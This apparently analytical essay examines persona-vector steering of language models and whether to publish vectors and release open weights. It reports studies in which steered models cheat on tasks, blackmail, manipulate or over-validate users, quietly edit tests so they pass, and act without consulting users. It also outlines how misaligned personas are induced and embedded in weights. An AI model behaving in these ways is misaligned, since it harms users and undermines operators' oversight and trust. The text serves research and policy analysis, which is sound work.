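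In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), steering a model with a vector for autonomy raised the share of its tool calls that ran code from 0% to 48%. All five vectors in the study, though meant for different traits, mainly made the model act more on its own and consult the user less. This behavior isn't malicious, but if a supplier had altered an agent's model this way, a company that had approved the agent because it asks before acting would be at risk.

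These directions represent emotions, situations and working habits, though it isn't clear that those labels are right. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that Anthropic's "desperate" direction may track a situation with no way forward, because adding it could produce calm, orderly cheating, whereas real desperation should look desperate. The right label makes no difference to a company whose agent cheats, but it matters to anyone screening vectors for danger, because a search for malicious characters would miss a vector computed from stories about tasks going badly.

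A model's words can also change more than its actions. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B with vectors for altruism and forgiveness while it played economic games. In one game, the model received $100 and chose how much to give another player. Adding the altruism vector raised the average gift from $15 to $55, so steering can affect decisions about money. Subtracting the vector made the model only slightly more selfish at first, and subtracting more of it made the model more generous again in two of the games.

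In several games, as Sun and Zhang steered the model more strongly toward forgiveness, the judge model rated its answers as more forgiving while its choices became less forgiving. In a game about trusting a partner who had cheated before, the steered model talked about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious $30 or so. A judge that only rates text can therefore be wrong about how a steered model will act, and most studies of malicious personas rely on such judges. These studies could overstate the danger from a model that talks like a villain, or miss the danger from one that talks kindly but acts badly.

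### How steered models affect people

The best evidence about effects on people comes from Kirk and colleagues' trials with 3,534 participants. The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the longer trial, 2,028 adults in the UK talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A second group had only one conversation.

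Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones left people more distressed when conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100) and more likely to feel understood (by 10 points). They also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 6 points. Neither emotional nor social health improved. People found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points in the first session, but by only 4 in the twentieth.

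Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects.

Moderate warmth had the largest effects. The warmest version put some people off, though its answers were no less coherent. An operator who wanted customers to become attached could look for the most effective strength in the same way, by trying several strengths on different groups.

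But that operator might not need steering. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 commercial and open models and found that a typical one released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to the most effective level of warmth. They also compared warm versions with cold ones, so their results don't show how much more harm a steered companion does than an ordinary chatbot. They cite lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users as a sign of public concern about chatbots, but don't link those deaths to steering.

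Operators can also make a model manipulative with a prompt. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model, a hidden goal and had it discuss public policy, money or health with participants. In one condition, they also told it to use manipulative techniques. The model was able to change what participants believed and did, including in tasks where they could commit money.

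The model's use of manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how well it persuaded people, so counting threats and guilt trips in a steered model's answers would be a poor way to estimate its influence. These experiments didn't test an openly malicious steered persona on people, and the earlier result from *Emergent Persuasion* gives some reason to doubt that it would try very hard to persuade them.

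### The theatrical villain

Steering may produce a cartoonish villain that is too obvious to fool anyone and less capable than the original model. Many published examples fit that description. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a steered model continue a sentence about a man called Alex who finds a security flaw in a major system. In one continuation, Alex raises an army and takes control of the world's economy. Another, in which he kills his business competitors, scored 89.5 out of 100 for evil.

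The scoring may be part of the problem. A quiet fraud would probably score lower for evil than a killing spree, so researchers who use these scores to choose vectors and strengths may end up favoring melodrama.

Anthropic's blackmail experiment gives a clearer example of malice making a villain less effective. Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" direction made the model blackmail more often. With a large amount, the model told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to bargain with.

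It may also be hard to combine malice with charm. Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at a time to Qwen3-8B, and in 40 of 171 pairs both traits became much weaker than alone. One of those pairs was evil and sycophancy, both of which a smooth manipulator would need. Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) had more success in *SYNC* with a method that adjusts the steering as the model writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, evil, flattery and fabrication increased together, though evil increased least. They tested only written answers, in two small models.

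In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards the "Dark Triad" of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, then gave it psychological questionnaires and everyday dilemmas. Its callousness score rose from 1.8 to 3.7 out of 5, while its score for understanding other people's emotions fell only from 3.9 to 3.5. It became much more willing to report a colleague's mistake for personal advantage, but no more willing to let a colleague take the blame or to hide a defect from a car buyer.

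Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may rely on separate processes in the model. If so, a model could exploit people without lying to them. Part of their evidence is that steering didn't change the model's answers in a game where it could lie for gain. But the game may not be sensitive enough, because a prompt describing a Machiavellian character didn't change the answers either. The same prompt raised the average score on the everyday dilemmas to 4.8 out of 5, compared with 2.2 under steering. On this evidence, an operator who controls the prompt would get a much nastier character by prompting than by steering, if the model follows the prompt.

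The main reply to skeptics is that harm depends on what a system says and does, whatever the psychological source of that behavior. Anthropic compares a model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance whether or not the actor shares those feelings. A blackmail email can harm its target even if the character behind it is a cliché. The "desperate" direction also increased cheating in cases where the model's reasoning read as composed and methodical, so a model can behave harmfully without sounding like a villain.

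How much the objection matters depends on who uses the persona. It is strongest for private users who want forbidden help, because they need a competent assistant, and a melodramatic villain is a bad one. It is weaker for an operator who wants to harass people, since abuse takes little subtlety or skill. An operator who wants to manipulate customers would lose them with a melodramatic villain, but could use a milder character, such as Kirk and colleagues' moderately warm companion.

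A supplier who secretly steers a model has the most reason to avoid a theatrical character, because any operator who tests the model would notice one that talks about raising armies. High steering strengths would also reveal the change by making answers incoherent. A character that validates users excessively, or a coding agent that quietly edits its tests so that they pass, is harder to spot in a few test conversations.

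## What does publishing a persona vector add, and what does withholding it prevent?

Publishing a persona vector for an open-weight model probably saves a skilled misuser a few hours of work. Withholding it prevents little if the method, the contrasting examples and the model are public. Publishing an altered model helps misusers more, because people who couldn't have made one can download and run it. Researchers have good reasons to induce bad characters, such as estimating the rate of very rare misbehavior, but most of this work doesn't require publishing the vector.

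### What there is to publish

Researchers who induce a misaligned character produce a finding, a method, code, a set of contrasting examples, a vector, the steered model's outputs and sometimes an altered model. They can publish any of these without the rest.

Findings are hard to keep secret. In May 2025, Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen were looking for misaligned persona features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) is their account of the work, which they stopped when they learned that OpenAI had done something similar. Two groups had reached much the same result at about the same time, so if either had kept quiet, the result would probably still have come out soon.

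The method for extracting persona vectors is also public, and mostly automatic. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, software can extract a vector from just a plain description of the trait.

Producing contrasting examples can take more effort. Moskvoretskii and colleagues limited one comparison to the evil persona because writing the extra prompts took so much human work. Leading commercial models also routinely refused to write the villain stories the researchers needed, so they generated drafts with a downloaded version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed, then selected and rewrote them by hand. Someone misusing the method can skip most of this work because the researchers published their full prompt sets. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a paper on more precise control of personas, also includes pairs of contrasting instructions for an evil character in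 its appendix.

Zeng and colleagues report that testing a vector across many settings took between 3 and 13 hours per trait on a single processor, depending on the model, the hardware and the length of the answers. If such a processor rents for $3 an hour, the longest of these runs costs less than $40. The tests determine where and how strongly to steer, so someone who downloads only the vector still has to run them, unless the best settings are published with it.

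Nobody has measured how much work each kind of release saves, so the following table is an estimate based on these costs.

| What is published | Work it saves a misuser | Work it saves a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Discovering that the attack is possible | Discovering which weakness to test for |
| Method | Inventing a procedure | Inventing a procedure for testing other models |
| Code | Perhaps some days of programming | The same programming, and some of the work of finding mistakes |
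| Contrasting examples | Writing text that many models refuse to write | The same writing, and the trouble of matching test conditions across studies |
| Vector | Some hours of computing, for one model and its close relatives | The same hours, and guesswork when repeating an experiment exactly |
| Steered outputs | Almost nothing if there are few, but a large set could serve as training data | Regenerating the answers to check how a judge scored them |
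| Altered model | Nearly everything, including the need for skill | Building a test subject for monitors and other defenses |

### What researchers released and withheld

Researchers have drawn the line in quite different places.

| Study | Released | Withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Code for refusal ablation | Nothing announced | Fine-tuning could already remove refusals |
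| Arditi and Chen | Code and autoencoders for two models | Nothing announced | To share early results |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Code, data and prompts | Harmful vectors | Misuse takes expertise and access to activations |
| Zeng and colleagues | Material on harmless traits, promised once the paper is accepted | The "evil" vector, its villainous examples and jailbreak prompts | To support audits without giving a recipe |
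| Vetter and colleagues | Code | Misaligned models, and the datasets that produce them, for general use | Fine-tuning attacks are already public |
| Wicaksana and colleagues | Prompts, vectors and code | Steered outputs, apart from a shortened example | Earlier work had already published the harmful material |

Wicaksana and colleagues withheld the steered text, which they describe as the only new objectionable material they created. It is also the easiest item to replace, because anyone with their vectors and code can produce more of it. Keeping it out of the repository has some value, since nobody will come across it there by accident, but it also makes the results a little harder to check. They used gpt-oss-20b to score every answer and didn't measure how well its scores agreed with human ratings, so a skeptical reader has to regenerate the answers before judging them.

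The paper admits that its method makes it easier to steer a model towards evil, but argues that the risk is limited. The method requires access to activations, which protects closed models. The paper also says that earlier work had already published the steering vectors. That is only partly reassuring, because the paper computed vectors for its own two models, and its method removes a search that rival methods have to repeat for each new model. Finally, the paper points out that the same method can suppress a persona. This benefit should be weighed against the risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk, since someone who wants a villain can apply the vector with a positive sign.

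Vetter and colleagues withheld the finished models and the data for making them, the items that would save a misuser the most work. The feature directions were already public because other groups had released the autoencoders. The paper adds to this by identifying which of the more than 100,000 features per model work, and that effectively gives the vector to any reader who has the autoencoder.

The researchers consider the added risk of publishing marginal because others had already documented how to misalign a model by fine-tuning. But in both Gemma models, steering with their best feature produced misaligned answers more often than fine-tuning did, and it needs no training data. Fine-tuning is therefore not a complete substitute for steering.

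Zeng and colleagues were the most cautious, which makes follow-up work harder for other researchers. Their evil-vector experiment lacked a random-vector control and an independent judge, and anyone who wants to repeat it with both would ideally use the same vector. Zeng and colleagues say that they may share sensitive material with reviewers, or with others who request it for legitimate research. That seems a sensible but fragile compromise, because a persona vector is a list of a few thousand numbers, small enough to paste into an email, and one careless recipient could make it permanently public.

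Authors often acknowledge the risk of misuse but don't change what they release. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes steering as inherently dual-use and makes all its code public. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) warns of impersonation and social engineering, urges people not to use its techniques to deceive anyone, and releases its prompts and code under the MIT License, which permits any use. These warnings don't prevent misuse, though publishing may well have been right in both cases, since neither paper sets out to build a malicious character.

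### Why researchers induce bad characters on purpose

The clearest benefit of publishing a persona vector is in measuring rare failures. A model that answers a million requests a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm each time, will give about one harmful answer a day, and ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that a quick test can miss many harmful answers. They put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For OLMo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

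Nobody can afford to ask every question 10,000 times, so Angell and colleagues steer the model to make it less safe, collect answers from the steered version, and correct for the steering afterwards:

estimated chance of harm = average of [h(x) × p(x) / q(x)]

Here x is an answer from the steered model, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model would write x with probability p(x), and the steered model would write it with probability q(x).

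Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. A sample of 500 answers would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time. Now suppose the steered model gives harmful answers half the time, and is 5,000 times as likely to produce each of them as the original is. Weighting each harmful answer by 1/5,000 and averaging over all the steered samples gives 1/2 × 1/5,000 = 1/10,000, which is the original model's rate. With 500 steered samples, this estimate is based on about 250 harmful answers.

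In their experiments, this method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also used it to test how much the wording of a request matters. When another model reworded the requests without trying to trick the model being tested, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the worst of 25 rewordings raised it from 0.02% to 45% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

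For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues steered with the refusal direction. They used persona vectors to estimate how often models flatter users or make things up. They didn't test a malicious persona, though the same formula would apply. They search for an unsafe version of the model that stays close to the original, because if steering is too strong, the model mostly writes answers that the original would never give, and the estimate becomes unreliable. A misuser might prefer a version much further from the original.

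Induced characters could also help to test monitors, the systems that check a model for signs of misbehavior. Measuring how often a monitor misses a villain requires villainous answers, which steering can produce on demand. But the test can easily become circular. If the monitor measures the component along v, and the researchers create their villain by adding v, they directly raise the number the monitor measures. In the toy example the component jumps from 0.6 to 5.6, so almost any threshold would detect the villain. A fair test would use a monitor that uses only the text, or a villain created some other way.

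Vetter and colleagues used induction to trace bad characters to the kind of text they might come from. They used steering to identify features that cause misalignment, then searched a million web pages for the documents that most strongly activated 23 of these features. They found stories about dark fictional characters, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. When they fine-tuned each model on the thousand documents that best matched a feature, that feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases.

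However, training on the documents did not produce a convincing villain. Cleaned-up versions of the human-written text led to at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent. Text written by another model, based on the same documents, led to up to 10.8%, with only 5% of answers incoherent. A developer who wants to filter pretraining data can learn from this what sort of material a villain feature responds to, but not whether removing that material would remove the feature. Vetter and colleagues had to search a public collection of web pages because the developers of the four models have not disclosed their training data.

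A developer may also want a villain's vector for the protective method described earlier, which adds the vector during fine-tuning. There is little evidence so far that this works. In Drake and Eberstadt's test, adding the vector neither helped nor harmed the model.

All these purposes require inducing a bad character, or at least computing its vector, but they rarely require publishing the result. A vector fits only one model and its close relatives, so a developer testing a new model has to compute a new one and gains more from the method and the code. The autoencoders are an exception. Vetter and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's for two of their four models, and training replacements would have been a substantial project, since Arditi and Chen trained theirs on 500 million activations.

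### Recomputing a withheld vector

The most common argument for publishing is that anyone could recompute the vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who withheld their vectors, provide the best support for this argument. To check their method, they recomputed the vectors using a different judge model to choose which answers to keep. For each trait, the overlap between the old and new vectors was at least 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. For the standard version of the evil vector, it was 0.994.

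People who run the released code on the released prompts should therefore get a vector almost identical to the one Moskvoretskii and colleagues withheld, unless sampling new answers from the model changes the vector more than changing the judge did. Even then, the difference would hardly matter, because the evil vectors they extracted from different kinds of text all worked despite pointing in quite different directions.

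Withholding the evil vector for gpt-oss-20b prevents a little more, because someone who wanted to misuse it would have to compute it from a less safe related model, as Zeng and colleagues did. But that model is public and the paper identifies it, so the extra obstacle is small.

The argument that others can recompute a vector themselves is much weaker for an exceptional one. The standard method gives an ordinary vector, and many of those do very little. The highest rates of misalignment came from the best of many candidates, about thirty in Gemma 3 and a thousand in GPT-4o. Publishing the best candidate saves other people the search as well as the computation. With an automatic judge, that search is modest work for thirty candidates but substantial for a thousand.

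There is also less reason to publish a persona vector that is easy to recompute. If a competent person can make it in an afternoon, withholding it delays an honest researcher by only an afternoon. The remaining reason to publish is to give others exactly the same numbers, which they need for little besides checking a disputed result.

### Skill and access

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also argue that turning a chatbot evil in this way takes technical expertise and access to its activations. They expect large companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to catch malicious alterations in testing before release. Smaller companies test less, but mostly use models that others host. Moskvoretskii and colleagues know of no large-scale incident traced to steering with a persona vector.

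This reasoning assumes that someone corrupts a company's chatbot against the company's wishes. It applies much less to an operator who wants the malicious character, since that operator can download an open model's weights and has no reason to run the tests. Restricting access to weights protects only models like GPT-4o, whose weights aren't public.

The claim in an ethics statement that a technique requires expertise holds only until somebody builds a convenient tool. In September 2025 another organization put Arditi and Chen's features on a public website with a steering interface, so people could try out a villainous feature without programming. The website is useful for research and teaching, and it is poorly suited to fraud because it offers only small models and its owner can switch it off.

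### Spreading a steered character as a download

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also claim that the danger of people uploading malicious models doesn't apply to persona vectors, because steering happens while the model runs and doesn't change the weights. This is true of steering as they performed it, but it doesn't rule out a steered character spreading as a download.

Adding the same vector in the same place for every piece of text is a fixed change, and Beckmann and Butlin's point about fine-tuning implies that weights can store such a change. In the closely related case of refusal ablation, Arditi and colleagues prove that erasing the refusal direction while the model runs is equivalent to permanently editing the weights. They erase a direction rather than add one, but their result shows that a change to a model's activations can be built into its weights.

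People do share models altered in this general way, such as the Llama model without refusals that Moskvoretskii and colleagues downloaded.

Some kinds of steering would be harder to store in a model's weights. Wicaksana and colleagues' method keeps changing where it adds each vector as the model writes, so no single fixed shift would reproduce it. With ordinary fixed steering, a model with a stored persona would look to its users like any other download. Its weights would differ from the original's, but so do those of every harmless fine-tuned model, so the difference alone would not reveal the persona.

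Withholding an altered model is less useful if the vector is published, because someone with the skill to store the vector in the weights can do so once and let people without that skill download the result.

### Small savings that add up

When Arditi and colleagues described refusal ablation in 2024, they acknowledged that it made misuse slightly easier. The method could remove the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing and, unlike fine-tuning, needed no examples of harmful answers. But they concluded that it did not substantially change the risk of releasing open models, because people already knew how to remove refusals by fine-tuning. They also saw a public benefit in showing how fragile the safeguards were, because governments and developers might otherwise rely on them.

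Their conclusion was reasonable given what people could already do. Nobody can say with confidence what effect publishing the paper had. Models that don't refuse requests are now easy enough to find that academics use them to write test material, but fine-tuning would have produced some of those models without the paper.

One can similarly argue that publishing a persona vector adds little, since prompts and fine-tuning can already produce malicious characters. But researchers can make this argument for every new paper, each time comparing it with what earlier papers have already made easy. Arditi and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning, Vetter and colleagues compared theirs with published fine-tuning attacks, and Wicaksana and colleagues pointed to vectors from earlier work.

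A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose it takes 100 hours to build a convincing malicious chatbot, and each of ten papers cuts the remaining time by a fifth. The time left at the end is

100 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 hours

None of the ten papers saved a misuser more than 20 hours, and the last saved fewer than three, but together they removed almost nine-tenths of the work. If many people would spend a day on such a project but not two weeks, the papers together greatly increased the number of people willing to attempt it, even though no single paper did.

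Defenders' work also gets faster, which the example leaves out. Zeng and colleagues propose a quick check that predicts from a model's ordinary answers whether steering would bring out a trait. It agreed with the full test for about nine in ten traits and needed roughly a thirtieth as many generated answers. Speedups like this probably help auditors more than misusers, because an auditor has to examine dozens of traits in every new model, while a misuser needs only one trait in one model.

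The example also assumes that misusers are limited by time. For many of the purposes described earlier, a prompt is enough, so making steering quicker to set up changes little. Where steering offers more than a prompt, the time saved stops mattering once somebody uploads a convincing altered model, because others can download it without needing the method, code or vector.

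## What does this mean for decisions to release model weights?

Releasing a model's weights is a larger step than publishing a persona vector, because anyone who downloads the weights can access the activations, and the developer can't recall the copies. Before a release, developers mainly test whether an altered copy could help with biological weapons or hacking. Published accounts of two prominent 2026 releases, Inkling and GLM-5.3, mention no test of steering towards a misaligned persona. Such a test would seldom settle the decision alone, because researchers have found a suitable direction in every model they searched. But it could show whether the new model is more harmful when steered this way than models people can already download.

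### What the weights give away

Anyone who has a model's weights can steer it with any persona vector that fits it, including vectors nobody has computed yet. They can also fine-tune the model or use refusal ablation. If the developer withholds the weights, outsiders can't use any of these methods unless the developer offers them.

A developer that keeps its weights private can also correct a bad character after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. People were downloading it more than three million times a month. If it had shown the same faults, OpenAI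 could have published a corrected version but could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

Websites that host models can delete them, which is a real barrier to casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Determined misusers can find copies elsewhere. In *Background*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gives the example of Mistral AI, which published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls.

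Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are released. Waiting therefore keeps both options available, but forgoes whatever good the model would have done in the meantime.

A model's size limits who can use this access. Inkling, which the US company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*), about thirty times as many as the largest model in the four main steering studies. Few people own hardware that can run it. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. A harasser or a small companion-app company would probably choose a smaller model, which might work nearly as well for their purposes.

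### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Developers of open models often report how frequently their models refuse unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these rates describe the released version, which a determined attacker would change. The researchers worked at OpenAI, and they tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could before the company released it.

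The imagined attacker had expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch. This attacker could train the model to stop refusing requests and to get better at biology or hacking. Stopping the refusals was easy. After some further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

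The researchers gave gpt-oss specialist training in biology and practice in using a web browser. They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and o3 had been rated below that level. The altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of four internal tests and below it on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, the only rival open model in that comparison.

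Training on 264 hacking puzzles achieved much less. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose, but the increase could be due to chance, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals for training to remove. Most failures happened because the models mismanaged their time, mishandled their tools or gave up on promising approaches.

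OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents the release decision as two questions: whether an attacker could bring the model up to High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI released the weights and kept the altered versions private.

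Wallace and colleagues didn't alter the rival models the way they altered gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. But the training data was limited and the software tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss.

OpenAI's study measured skills, not character. Zeng and colleagues later steered gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model, into an evil character. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's conclusion, since an evil persona gives a model no new knowledge of biology. But repeating the study on a new model wouldn't show a developer how that model would treat a lonely customer after someone had steered it.

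### What developers tested in 2026

OpenAI was unusual in reporting tests of an altered model. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025, each from a different organization. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss described tests of tampering, and none described a staged release or training to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may do things they don't report.

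Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tested Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge and misuse, gave four outside organizations early access, and trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. Two of the outside tests were related to personas. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders.

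Thinking Machines doesn't mention repeating either test on an altered copy. It tested the compliant versions on weapons knowledge and hacking, where they offered nothing new compared with existing open models. Its account doesn't mention steering either, though someone may have tried it. Willison found Inkling's model card, the document that describes a model to its users, much shorter than he expects from US labs. The company was also cautious about Inkling-Small, planning to hold back its weights until after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

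In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners would use the model in controlled environments in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT License. Both articles are about hacking and don't mention any test of the model's character.

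Three months later, Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It lists steering among the alterations that a developer's worst-case analysis should cover, and Casper and colleagues give a similar list. In both, steering is one of many ways around a model's safeguards, and neither work describes a test for malicious personas.

The framework also leaves out loss-of-control risks, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes them worse than closed release. Steering experiments give some reason to revisit that exclusion. Adding a direction for things going badly made Qwen3.6-27B cheat more often on a coding task, and outsiders could add the direction because the model's weights were open. However, cheating on one coding task falls far short of loss of control.

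### How officials apply marginal risk

Most official discussion of open weights uses the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. For malicious personas it has two parts: a release may draw in new misusers, and it may make existing ones more effective. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 operators already run manipulative companions on existing models. A new model attracts 50 more operators and makes every companion 10% more harmful. If we count harm in units of what one operator does today, then

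marginal risk = (1,050 × 1.1) − 1,000 = 155

The total afterwards is 1,155. A developer deciding whether to release one model would look at the additional 155, while a government trying to protect the public has to deal with all 1,155. If the new model were no more convincing and no easier to steer than existing ones, its marginal risk would be close to zero, however large the total.

NTIA's report from 2024 sets out the strictest version. In *Background*, the agency counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

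- Open weights make the risk greater than closed weights do.
- The risk is greater than the risk from other technologies and from smaller AI models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- The risk comes from future releases, over and above the models people can already download.

Malicious personas don't easily meet any of these conditions. Steering requires access to activations, but a prompt can also make a closed model manipulative, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro. Researchers have induced misaligned characters in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the risk isn't limited to large models. Many models that respond to steering are already public. By NTIA's standard, a new release would matter only to the extent that its malicious personas were more capable or persuasive than those of existing models.

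NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them at that time, but kept open the possibility of later restrictions. It also recognized that evidence that would justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts marginal risk as one approach but warns that it is hard to estimate and that small increases can add up over successive releases. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about their own results. They recommend also considering absolute risk, because open models could gradually become dangerous without anyone objecting to any single release.

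Tse and colleagues match the amount of testing to a model's abilities. Models that exceed the best closed ones get the most intensive testing and outside audits, while models well below them get only light checks. This makes sense for hacking but works poorly for personas, because people can become attached to a chatbot that is far less capable than the best models. Kirk and colleagues found their effects with Llama 3.1 70B, an old model by 2026 standards.

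Tse and colleagues summarize the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as requiring providers of open models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, maintain cybersecurity, and track and report serious incidents. The code is voluntary, and its signatories include Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Storing a malicious persona in the weights can leave generality and capabilities largely unchanged, so whether the person who did it would take on a provider's duties seems to depend on whether regulators count the persona as a significant change in systemic risk.

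In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of this use is hard to track and that the models' behavior can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Both findings would also apply to a character that a supplier had hidden in a model. But a supplier can alter an American model just as easily, so checking a model's country of origin wouldn't reveal the change.

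How much one developer's decision matters also depends on how soon others release a similar model. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. By any of these estimates, a developer that withholds its weights delays public access to similar abilities by months, unless other developers also withhold theirs.

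### The case for judging capability alone

A developer can't control which character strangers will give its model, so it could assume the worst one and ask what the model could do. Thinking Machines already reasons this way about refusals, which it doesn't treat as a durable safeguard. Tse and colleagues also want developers to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. This approach also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. If a model can't help a fully informed expert design a pathogen, adding a villain vector won't supply the missing knowledge.

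Capability also matters most where the potential harm is greatest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A malicious persona would do little to help a model develop such attacks.

It is difficult to decide which capabilities to test. Tests of biology and hacking don't measure how well a model could keep a lonely person attached to it or encourage a patient's worst ideas. Supporters can add manipulation to the list, and the general framework that Tse and colleagues build on does set limits for large-scale persuasion. But developers would then have to test a model that is trying to manipulate people, because testing a polite assistant would underestimate what the weights make possible. Testing for worst-case capability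 therefore requires some persona testing too.

### The case that steering changes nothing

People who want a malicious model can already get one by fine-tuning or prompting. Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

There is also a mathematical argument. Since fine-tuning can build a fixed vector into the weights, every model with ordinary fixed steering should have a fine-tuned equivalent. It follows that

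harm from the worst possible fine-tuned copy ≥ harm from the worst possible steered copy

A developer that had tested fine-tuning thoroughly would then have no need to test steering.

The inequality is about the worst copy that fine-tuning could produce, but a developer tests only a few copies. In experiments by Cao's and Vetter's groups, steering often scored higher than fine-tuning. OpenAI and Thinking Machines fine-tuned their models for obedience or skill and then measured skill. Those tests wouldn't reveal a cruel or clingy character.

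Steering may also remove an obstacle, because someone who steers with a known feature needs no harmful training data. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning can take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, but that nobody knows how much the need for training data holds attackers back. Even so, supporters of this view are probably right that steering adds few new misusers, since a prompt is easier than either method and is often enough.

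### The case for testing steered copies

A developer's alignment results describe the model it built. Apollo Research's findings about scheming, for example, are evidence about Inkling, not about a version that a supplier has altered. An operator could download an altered copy and wrongly rely on the original's test results. If the developer knew that its model easily became a clinician who validates everything, it could warn operators in the model card, and they could check for that behavior before letting patients use the model.

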